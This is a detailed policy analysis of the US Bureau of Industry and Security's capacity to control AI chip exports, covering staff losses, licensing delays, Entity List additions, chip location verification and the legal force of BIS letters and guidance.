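The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that the request concentrates almost entirely on enforcement and neglects support for licensing. The firm has an interest in the matter because its clients want faster licences, but the budget figures support its objection. Of the $215 million increase, about 83 per cent would go to enforcement and 5 per cent, or $11.7 million, to the 38 engineers and technical experts. The Section 232 programme would get $20 million, more than the engineers. Kessler also justified the engineers as support for enforcement, so any help they gave to licence reviewers or rule-writers would be incidental.

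In its 2026 request, BIS proposed dropping unnecessary licence requirements and moving staff to the riskiest transactions, which would let the same number of people do more useful work. But the November 2026 rule has since given the licensing staff more work.

More agents would help most against smuggling, where someone is breaking a clear rule. Agents cannot stop sales that a gap in the rules allows, such as sales of the H800 before October 2023 and the H20 before April 2025. Engineers who found such gaps early could prevent more shipments than a large investigative unit, at a small fraction of the cost. The engineers would also make agents more productive, since each agent already depends on overstretched technical staff.

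The next few million dollars look better spent on engineers than on enforcement, even if enforcement should get most of the total. At CBO's estimate of $390,000 per expert, a tenth of the enforcement increase would pay for about 46, nearly twice as many as H.R. 7003 would allow. It is unclear whether BIS could recruit and keep that many, and GS-13 pay would make it harder.

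## Staff losses since 2025 and what they changed

Since January 2025 BIS has had to replace experienced staff who left, as well as compete for new ones. It has also decided fewer licence applications, published fewer chip rules and added far fewer companies to the Entity List. The departures probably caused some of this, but new political leaders, a long government shutdown and a trade truce with China came in the same period.

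### Who left

The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), the April investigation that TTNews carried under another title. Its figures come from sources of very different quality:

| What Bloomberg reported | Where the figure came from |
| --- | --- |
| BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 per cent | Office of Personnel Management |
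| Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left | LinkedIn profiles, the BIS website and interviews |
| Ten of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025 | Bloomberg's own review |
| At least 15 licensing officers had gone | Some of the people interviewed |
| The International Policy Office, which worked with allies on controls, was empty | Several of the people interviewed |
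| About half of the roughly 85 people in the office for information and communications technology had gone | One person |

The headcount is the most reliable of these, and it fits GAO's figures. Those figures imply that BIS had 533 people at the end of fiscal 2024, so about 430 would have remained.

The estimate for Export Administration is rougher. The figure of 218 comes from a March 2024 budget request and matches GAO's count of funded positions, some of which were vacant, so the share of actual employees who left was probably a little over a fifth. Bloomberg counted departures without subtracting replacements and did not give a normal year's turnover for comparison. LinkedIn also misses people who never update their profiles.

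The seniority of the people who left matters more than the exact number. Bloomberg counted at least 13 division directors, office directors and assistant secretaries who had left, nine of them after a decade or more at BIS. One was the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Some remaining managers were doing two jobs. Export Administration had no permanent head because the White House had withdrawn its nominee, and the acting head was due to move elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

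Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* reported in March 2025 that Borman and Eileen Albanese, the former director of the Office of National Security Controls, had left or were about to. Karen NiesVogel, who had run the Office of Exporter Services, was also leaving, though she had long planned to retire. Two former officials said that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technology areas. In such an area, one resignation can leave nobody who knows why a threshold is where it is or what the bureau decided about a similar product five years ago.

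People left for different reasons. *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, an August 2025 Reuters report on Marine Link, described buyouts, resignations and experts whom BIS had pushed out. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked under Trump. That may be true of some of them, but their knowledge is no easier to replace.

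BIS has been hiring again. The same person said the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, which would roughly restore the 2024 headcount. But Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) says it has mainly been recruiting agents and overseas officers. BIS could therefore return to its 2024 size with fewer people who can assess chips. The headcount Bloomberg reported in April appears to be the latest published. In July, Warren asked BIS in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee how many people had left since Trump took office and how many it had replaced.

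### How long licences take

Published figures for the average wait range from 38 days to more than 300, largely because they cover different licences:

| Figure from | Period | Licences covered | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | Fiscal 2023 | All processed applications | 38 days |
| BIS | Calendar 2024 | All processed applications | 60 days |
| BIS | Calendar 2025 | All processed applications | 62 days |
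| Semiconductor Industry Association | First half of 2025 | Members' chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan | 76 days |
| CSIS | Early 2026 | Applications by 31 exporters, mostly large chip and technology firms | Over 180 days at 56% of firms |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. If the 2024 figure is right, 22 of the 24 days added in the rise from 38 days to 62 came before Trump returned to office, although critics generally blame the present administration for the increase. BIS doesn't explain the earlier rise. A long pause on many firearms licences, which began in October 2023, and the growing complexity of the chip rules may have contributed.

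But the average processing time leaves out applications that are still waiting. If BIS decides easy cases in 40 days and sets hard ones aside, its average stays low until it decides the hard ones. Some applications had been pending for one to two years when the US-China Business Council (2026) surveyed its members. More than half of the companies said comparable licences had taken one to three months before this administration.

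The chip industry's 76-day figure is not directly comparable either. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chip exports to allied countries need a licence only if the chip could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. The cases that do need a licence may be unusually difficult, although that wouldn't explain why they were taking longer than before.

The longest reported waits are in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A third of the firms reported average waits of more than 300 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the 90-day limit. CSIS recruited the firms through three industry associations and warned that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that some chip exporters face very long waits,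 but not that most do.

### How many licences BIS decides

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 per cent fewer than the 37,943 in fiscal 2023. The fiscal 2023 figure was close to the average for the previous five years. The Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2024) counted 189,814 applications over fiscal 2018 to 2022, or about 38,000 a year.

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the fall from 2024 to 2025 was about 25 per cent. The person who gave BIS's side attributed it partly to a 15 per cent fall in applications and partly to the 43-day government shutdown that began in October 2025. Those two factors could account for the whole fall. If applications fell by 15 per cent and BIS did no licensing for 43 days, or 12 per cent of the year, its output would fall by 25 per cent (0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75).

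That calculation assumes that licensing stopped completely during the shutdown and that BIS did not catch up by the end of the year. BIS told Congress only that the shutdown "slowed" reviews. The calculation also assumes that BIS kept pace with new applications for the rest of 2025, but by August a US official had told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades.

If BIS processed 25 per cent fewer applications in 2025, received 15 per cent fewer and had kept pace in 2024, its backlog grew by roughly 4,000 during the year. If each of those applications eventually took 300 days, including them would raise the 2025 average processing time from 62 days to about 90. Both percentages come from anonymous sources. The 2024 annual report should make it possible to check them, but Warren was still asking for it in July 2026.

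The delays may also have caused some of the fall in applications. Several firms told CSIS they had stopped pursuing certain sales because licensing had become too unpredictable, and a fifth were restructuring their business to avoid items under particular ECCNs.

### Fewer rules and a stalled Entity List

Between October 2023 and 20 January 2025, BIS published at least seven chip rules in the Federal Register, counting corrections. Over the next 22 months it published about five. In 2025 it corrected the foundry rule and withdrew standing permissions for some foreign-owned chip factories in China. In 2026 it issued the January policy on chips such as the H200, a July rule giving the United Arab Emirates better terms, and the November rule on remote access.

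The annual report is a poor basis for this comparison. It lists 13 regulatory changes between Trump's inauguration and the end of September 2025, but one is a press release and three are guidance documents. Its list for the last months of the Biden administration omits the December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory.

A count of published rules also leaves out controls that BIS imposed by letter. In April 2026, BIS sent several American equipment makers letters barring sales to certain facilities of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026).

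The fall in Entity List additions is much sharper:

| Period | Entries added |
| --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2022 | 463 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 465 |
| March 2025 | 82 |
| September 2025 | 32 |
| October 2025 | 29 |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 7 |

Counts of Entity List additions for 2025 differ slightly because the 29 entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) were 26 entities and three addresses. The three months' entries add up to 143, while BIS gives a total of 142 for the year.

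Warren's letter contains a larger discrepancy about Entity List additions. She reports none since 9 October 2025, then asks why there had been only four in 2026. Four appears to be the number of BIS Federal Register notices of all kinds, which she gives in the same passage as the zero. Miller Chevalier found no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, and CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) also dates the halt to October 2025.

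The Entity List becomes less useful when it stops growing, because smugglers can set up new companies faster than BIS names them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that the seven companies added in November 2026 were Megaspeed and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert chips.

### Which explanation fits

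Each proposed cause should have left a different pattern:

| Possible cause | What the figures should show |
| --- | --- |
| Lost expertise | Growing delays as people leave, especially for technical items, whatever the destination |
| Control by senior officials | Applications that pass technical review and then wait |
| The shutdown | A fall in late 2025, followed by a recovery |
| Fewer applications | Fewer decisions but shorter waits |
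| Restraint towards China | Fewer new controls on China, with little change elsewhere |

Fewer applications and the shutdown help explain the number of licences, but they don't explain the waiting times well. A 15 per cent drop in applications should have made BIS faster, and the shutdown came too late to explain the 76-day average in early 2025 or the backlog that August.

Several complaints in the CSIS survey are consistent with a loss of expertise. Firms said they waited a long time for an officer to be assigned to their application, and that too few BIS staff knew enough about semiconductors. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025), Ron Kirk, a former US trade representative who now advises exporters, also blamed staff cuts.

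Export Administration lost about a fifth of its staff and BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications, but the similarity of these figures is weak evidence that the departures caused the drop. The departures were spread over more than a year, so the average loss during 2025 was smaller. Industry officials were also already complaining about a shortage of licensing officers in early 2025, before most of the departures.

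The timing better supports control by senior officials as the cause of the delays. In February 2025, before Kessler arrived, BIS put many new applications on hold while James Rockas, the acting Under Secretary, reviewed them. Export Compliance Daily confirmed the holds in the bureau's online tracking system. A former official complained to senators that Rockas was personally deciding applications on which the departments had already agreed, and applications at that stage could not have been waiting for an engineer.

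Bloomberg's sources said BIS had told officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted for months. Some processing seems to have continued, because Export Compliance Daily found an approval dated 25 February. A year later, according to people familiar with the meeting, Kessler told staff that there had been no pause and that BIS's statistics showed no change in the number of licences issued. The person who spoke for BIS's side called accounts of that meeting false.

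The CSIS survey suggests that the problem continued under Kessler, who has insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. Several firms said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at final approval, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. The 20 firms for which China was a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the other seven. These groups are small, but even 135 days is well over the legal limit, so a hold on China licences can't be the whole explanation.

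Restraint towards China best explains why additions to the Entity List stopped. They stopped in the same month that Trump and Xi agreed their truce, which also led BIS to suspend its rule extending the list to companies' affiliates. A Reuters report carried by Air Freight News said the department had put actions restricting exports to China on hold after the truce. Drezner (2026) quotes a Politico report that officials were under orders "not to rock the boat" before Trump's trip to Beijing.

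According to Warren's letter, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks. If so, staff had identified enough candidates, and someone above them had decided not to act. Some rules may have been held back in the same way. Sources told Reuters in August 2025, before the truce, that BIS had been holding finished drafts for months.

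The restraint had limits, as the letters about Hua Hong show. It also eased quickly in November 2026, after a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then the former chief executive of Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The listing of Megaspeed followed a week later. BIS can't have rebuilt its technical staff in those few weeks, so a staff shortage probably had not been delaying either measure. But the remote-access rule is weak evidence that BIS could still write a complicated regulation, because the bureau credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

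Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that, for most of the period, the bureau's new rules were shorter and technically simpler than before. They expected this to continue "by choice or necessity" and saw some advantage in it for exporters. Simpler rules are easier to follow, but a bureau would also write them if it had lost the people who could draft complicated ones. The published record isn't enough to tell whether the bureau simplified its rules by choice or necessity.

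Political restraint probably stopped the Entity List additions. Senior review and a smaller staff probably both slowed licensing, but how much each contributed is unclear. BIS could largely resolve this by publishing how long applications wait for an officer, for the other departments and for final approval.

### Rising penalties and stalled investigations

The administration answers the charge of decline by saying that BIS used to approve too much and punish too little. It says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and SMIC, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. On this view, licensing is slower partly because BIS now scrutinises applications properly. That is a fair defence of long reviews for Huawei's suppliers, but not for routine sales to allies.

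Indictments from BIS cases rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, and end-use checks reached 1,840 in fiscal 2025, about 400 more than the year before. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) had noticed no necessary link between staff departures and the level of enforcement.

These totals are a poor measure of technical capacity, though. BIS's convictions for fiscal 2025 include one for a stolen-car scheme and one for sending drones to Mexican drug smugglers, and neither case required calculating a chip's TPP. One case, against Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025.

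Former officials say dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). They say investigators became so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. The account relies on insiders, some of whom may have fallen out with Lutnick. The administration has disputed a related claim that he held up chip policy, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026).

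If the former officials are right, record penalties and stalled investigations could easily have happened at the same time. Large export cases take years, so the fines of 2025 and 2026 mostly result from work that agents and engineers did before the departures. Any investigations that BIS dropped in 2025 would lead to fewer penalties towards the end of the decade.

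## Technical help from other agencies, laboratories, industry and allies

BIS can replace some of the expertise it has lost with help from outside the agency. Other departments have engineers and intelligence, chip companies know their own products, and foreign customs officers see servers that American agents never will. Better software could also take over some of the searching that analysts do by hand. As with contractors, though, BIS still needs staff who can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers.

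### Other parts of the government

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) reviews export licence applications for the Defense Department. Its engineers and scientists can judge what a product would add to a foreign military, and can take harder questions to the armed services' laboratories. Defense already has the kind of hiring authority that H.R. 7003 would give BIS, so it may be able to pay a chip specialist more than BIS can.

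DTSA's staff also review weapons exports, which the State Department licenses, and foreign investments in American companies, so AI chips take up only part of their time. They mostly see the sales that BIS refers to them. Exporters don't apply for a licence to sell a chip designed to fall just below a threshold, so DTSA has no particular reason to look at it.

Staff at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories know more about large computers than anyone else in government because they run some of the largest. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 37,632 AMD processors, each capable of about 383 teraflops at 16 bits, for a total of roughly 231 million TPP. That is 19 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. An engineer who schedules work on such a machine would know what kind of network two data centres need to train one model together, and might recognise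 fabricated usage logs.

Energy Department semiconductor specialists helped BIS with the 2022 rule, and federal law allows BIS to pay a laboratory for further work, though it would need money and a well-defined task. The laboratories also depend on companies that BIS regulates. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced plans for a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors at Argonne National Laboratory and two AMD supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The laboratories therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with their suppliers, although they don't profit from sales to China.

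Defense, Energy and State also help decide what to control next. According to GAO, all three are core members of BIS's Emerging Technology Steering Committee, which identifies new technologies that may need controls and works out possible limits for them. A laboratory engineer who noticed in 2023 that the controls had no limit on memory bandwidth could have raised it there.

Intelligence agencies help more with the parties to a sale than with the product itself. They may know who really owns a buyer, who paid for a shipment or where the servers went. This information is hard to use because an officer can't quote a classified intercept in a letter refusing a licence, and a prosecutor who relies on one risks having to reveal it to the defence. Agents may therefore have to spend time establishing the same fact again from customs records or company filings.

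The government's AI specialists are at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI mainly tests models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model did better on almost all of them. Such tests help BIS judge whether Chinese developers are catching up despite the controls, but they don't show which chips the developers used or how they got them. CAISI's knowledge is more directly relevant when BIS controls the models themselves, as it did temporarily with two of Anthropic's.

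### The technical advisory committees

BIS gets formal advice from industry through its technical advisory committees. Most members come from companies that make or use controlled products, and officials from several departments sit with them. Members serve for up to four consecutive years and need a Secret clearance because BIS may show them classified material.

The most important committee for AI chips is the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which covers semiconductors, computers and telecommunications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2024) lists technical specifications and the worldwide availability of products among its subjects. Availability matters because if a foreign company sells an equivalent chip, refusing an American sale may do little more than move the order elsewhere.

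Part of each meeting is usually open to the public. The committee closes the rest when members discuss trade secrets or unpublished BIS rules. Secrecy helps prevent stockpiling, but companies without a seat learn about a draft later than competitors on the committee, and outsiders can't check whether BIS ignored good advice or accepted bad advice.

The committees have continued to schedule meetings since 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee* (2025) announced one for 23 and 24 April 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Export Control Experts to Meet Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists another for 27 and 28 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also lists an Emerging Technology committee meeting for 2 June 2026. All three are advance notices, so they don't prove that the meetings took place or that anyone acted on the advice.

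The two 2025 meetings were about 125 days apart, slightly more than the 120 days that McCaul's amendment would allow. Whether BIS shows the committees its draft rules matters more than how often they meet. It is unclear whether any committee saw the November 2026 rule before BIS published it.

### When the experts work for the companies BIS regulates

A chip company knows how hard it would be to change its product, and it gains if BIS overestimates the difficulty. In March 2026, for example, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill that would require chip tracking, calling the technology "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately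 Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review.

Foster's account is open to doubt because he wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia had announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, which makes his account easier to believe. His statement and the trade association's could both be true, since the association also speaks for firms whose chips may lack features that Nvidia's have. An official who had asked only the association would have been much more pessimistic about what was possible.

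Excluding the companies also has drawbacks. A networking engineer could probably have noticed in an afternoon that the 2022 rule seemed to cover ordinary internet routers. Companies also know which suppliers a definition will affect and how long a test takes, and BIS would need a great many staff to find this out itself.

BIS can reduce the conflict by asking companies for measurements instead of opinions, and by asking firms with opposing interests the same question. If Nvidia says something is impossible, a company that sells location software will look hard for flaws in that claim, and Nvidia will look just as hard for flaws in the software company's promises. A national laboratory can then test whatever remains in dispute.

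Useful analysis can also come from companies that don't sell chips. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. TSMC informed the Commerce Department. In November, BIS ordered TSMC by letter to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it issued the foundry rule.

BIS had other reasons to worry about foundries, but the sequence of events leaves little doubt that the teardown prompted the change. Paperwork had not revealed the problem because a company other than Huawei had ordered the dies. Finding it required opening the package and examining the silicon, which TechInsights already had the equipment and staff to do.

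### Data and software in place of staff

BIS's ageing computer systems limit how much work it can automate. In March 2024, a House committee asked Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, whether the bureau had the technology it needed. He answered with "an emphatic no", according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload*. His staff were extracting data by hand to answer the committee's questions.

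The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described agents enforcing the controls with "Google searches and giant spreadsheets". It also cited a House committee's finding that BIS had employed only one Mandarin speaker, later two. It proposed using machine learning and commercial databases to process applications and spot suspicious shipments. Some of this work has since become much easier because current AI models translate Chinese company filings and procurement notices well. An analyst who can't read Mandarin can now search them, though someone fluent should still check a passage before BIS blacklists a company because of it.

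Trade data can reveal smuggling. If one country records $500 million of server exports to Malaysia but Malaysia records only $200 million of imports from that country, an analyst should ask where the rest went. Analysts should also look into a company that is six months old and has no website but buys $50 million of computers. The same four-digit customs heading covers laptops and AI servers, but the declared price helps distinguish them, since a server with eight advanced chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

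Software of this kind saves work but also creates it. Suppose BIS screens 100,000 server shipments, of which smugglers will divert 100. A program that catches 90 per cent of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 90 good leads and 999 bad ones. Analysts would have to look at about 12 shipments for each real case they found. That is far less work than checking all 100,000, but BIS would still need people to do it, and engineers to identify the chips in the suspicious shipments.

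H.R. 4920 would authorise $25 million a year for four years for new BIS systems, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026). That is about seven times what BIS requested for modernisation in its 2025 budget. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, but Congress would still have to pass it and appropriate the money separately. CBO expected the spending to continue until 2031, so BIS would be using some of its old systems for years even if work started promptly.

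### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not gone to China or another prohibited destination. The most detailed version made public before December 2026 was an amendment to the House defence bill, offered in June by the Act's lead sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga. It would let BIS accept regular audits at the customer's site, statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, automatic location checks, or another method that BIS considers reliable. BIS could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

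The automatic check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away:

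distance ≤ (200 km per ms × 4 ms) ÷ 2 = 400 km

A landmark in Singapore would work well for the 64 servers in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than the fibre allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network could also cause the delay.

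The time a chip spends signing also adds to its possible distance from the landmark, by 500 kilometres if signing takes 5 milliseconds. That hardly matters in southern Malaysia, but Hanoi is only about 330 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so the same delay there could make the check useless. Smugglers might also extract a chip's secret key and use a copy of it near the landmark, or disconnect the chip from the internet, although a lost connection would at least be a sign that something needs checking.

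Huizenga's text would allow BIS to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. That could help an inspector who now arrives with only an invoice and a list of serial numbers. The text does not direct BIS to require physical changes to the hardware, "kill switches" that disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

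Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sound, particularly after prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown auditors replica servers. BIS could address this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports and focus its limited staff on smuggling. Some location-technology companies also support the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that one of them, GeoComply, signed a letter in its favour in June 2026. These companies may gain customers if the bill passes, so their support deserves the same caution as the chip industry's doubts.

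#### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators had included it and two other chip measures in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported.

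On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes chip tracking. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The bill's tracking provisions may differ from Huizenga's June text.

#### The engineers it would take

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would create enough work at BIS for ten more full-time employees, costing an average of $240,000 each and $12 million in total by 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. CBO doesn't estimate how many would be engineers.

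Just writing the standard would take specialists in firmware security, cryptography, network measurement and chip design. They would have to decide how quickly a chip must respond, who runs the landmarks and how well a chip must protect its key, then look for ways to defeat the system before smugglers find them. Five or six good people might manage this with a laboratory's help. BIS's licensing engineers mostly classify products and review sales, so few of them are likely to have these skills.

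The number of people needed afterwards would depend on false alarms. If a million chips abroad report every month and one in a thousand fails for innocent reasons, BIS could get 1,000 alerts a month. At an hour each, those alerts would occupy about seven people, most of the ten CBO estimated. Huizenga's text would reduce the number of alerts by giving companies a reasonable time to investigate or repair a fault before reporting it. Eight chips in one broken server should also count as a single problem.

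The deadlines are a bigger obstacle. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days after enactment to report on possible methods, 270 to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. An engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance might not start work until after BIS had published its proposal, so BIS would have to borrow people at first. NIST, which has written cryptographic standards for decades, would be a sensible source.

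### What other governments can do

American agents can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or interrogate an engineer in the Netherlands without local help. The governments whose help matters most have quite different powers:

| Government | Main legal powers | Responsible authority | Example of enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | EU export rules, plus national licences for advanced chipmaking machines since 2023 | Foreign Ministry and Customs | A court jailed a former employee of the toolmaker ASML for three years in July 2025 for passing chipmaking information to Russia |
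| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, covering 23 more types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Police arrested three men from the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki in 2020, wrongly |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act for exports, National Security Act for key technologies | International Trade Administration | Prosecutors charged three people in August 2025 over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process |
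| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Singapore Customs | Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act, with a permit requirement for American AI chips since July 2025 | Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | The ministry looked into reports in June 2025 that a Chinese company was using local servers to train AI |

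Published staff figures are scarce, and general customs headcounts reveal little about how many officials can assess a chip.

The Netherlands and Japan matter mainly because their companies make machines that Chinese chip factories need. Both governments can restrict exports of these machines under their own laws, even if the machines contain no American parts. The MATCH Act, another of the chip measures in the December defence bill, would push allies to restrict more of them. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that legislators had softened the act but that it would still bar American technology from several advanced tools exported to China. BIS staff would have to discuss with Dutch and Japanese engineers which tools to include, but Bloomberg's sources said in April that the office responsible for working with allies was empty.

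Japan's example in the table shows the harm that a wrong technical finding can cause. Ohkawara Kakohki makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder. Its machines needed an export licence if they could sterilise themselves internally, because that would make them safer to use for producing biological weapons. Police concluded that the machines could do this and arrested three men. The company's tests showed that some parts never got hot enough to kill the relevant bacteria, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. By then, one of the men had died of a cancer that doctors diagnosed while he was in detention. In May 2025, the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests were unlawful and ordered the authorities to pay about 166 million yen.

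Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need Taiwan's permission as well as America's to supply them. The case over TSMC's secrets is about espionage, and the alleged beneficiary was a Japanese toolmaker, but it shows one of Taiwan's advantages, which is that its prosecutors can ask the engineers who developed a process what a stolen document reveals.

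Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors instead accused the three men of deceiving the server suppliers about who would use the machines, which had gone on to Malaysia. Such a fraud case depends on what the buyers told the sellers, so prosecutors may not have to prove anything about TPP. But a company that told no lies in Singapore may have committed no crime there, even if its shipment broke American law.

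Malaysia requires a permit to export, transship or transit American AI chips, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days ahead. This should help against servers that pass through Malaysia on their way to China, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting servers that stay there, which is the problem the November 2026 rule addresses.

Under that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it threatens them with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. This will be difficult to apply fairly, because a government that ignores smuggling may produce the same figures as one that has too few trained inspectors. The second government would benefit more from a few weeks of help from an American engineer than from a penalty.

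## Letters, guidance notes and advisory opinions, and their legal force

BIS tells people what it requires in at least ten ways. Only a regulation goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and applies to everyone who handles the item. A letter can bind a single company just as firmly. A guidance note isn't formally binding, but it can still change what companies around the world are willing to buy.

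### Ten ways to state a requirement

| Form | Main EAR provision | Whom it binds | Public? | Speed | Can a company rely on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | § 736.2 and the parts it refers to | Everyone dealing with items subject to the EAR | Yes | Months to draft, but can take effect on publication | Yes, until BIS amends it |
| "Is informed" letter | § 744.21(b) and similar paragraphs in part 744 | The recipient | Only if someone discloses it | A day to issue or withdraw | Yes, for the recipient's own duties |
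| Licence condition | § 750.7 | The licence holder and others the licence names | No | Issued with the licence; BIS can change it without notice under § 750.8 | Yes, for the licensed sale |
| Classification ruling | § 748.3(b) | The applicant, for the item described | No | 14 days under § 750.2 | Largely, while the item and the rule stay the same |
| Advisory opinion | § 748.3(c) | Nobody; it gives BIS's view of the facts described | Seldom | 30 days under § 750.2 | Partly; it does not commit BIS to granting a licence |
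| FAQ | None | Nobody directly | Yes | Days or weeks; BIS can edit it at any time | As evidence of BIS's reading |
| Guidance note | None of its own | Nobody directly, but it can affect what a company "knows" | Yes | Days or weeks | As evidence of BIS's reading |
| Red-flag letter | Supplement No. 3 to part 732 | The recipient, who must resolve the warning | No | Days | No; it is a warning, not a permission |
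| Press release | None | Nobody | Yes | Hours | Weakly |
| Spoken advice | None | Nobody | No | Immediate | Hardly, since it is difficult to prove |

Part 744 of the EAR has a separate "is informed" power for each kind of danger. According to McPherson (2022), BIS used § 744.21, which covers military uses, for its 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or a designee issues the letters. That official can also give notice by telephone if a written version follows within two working days.

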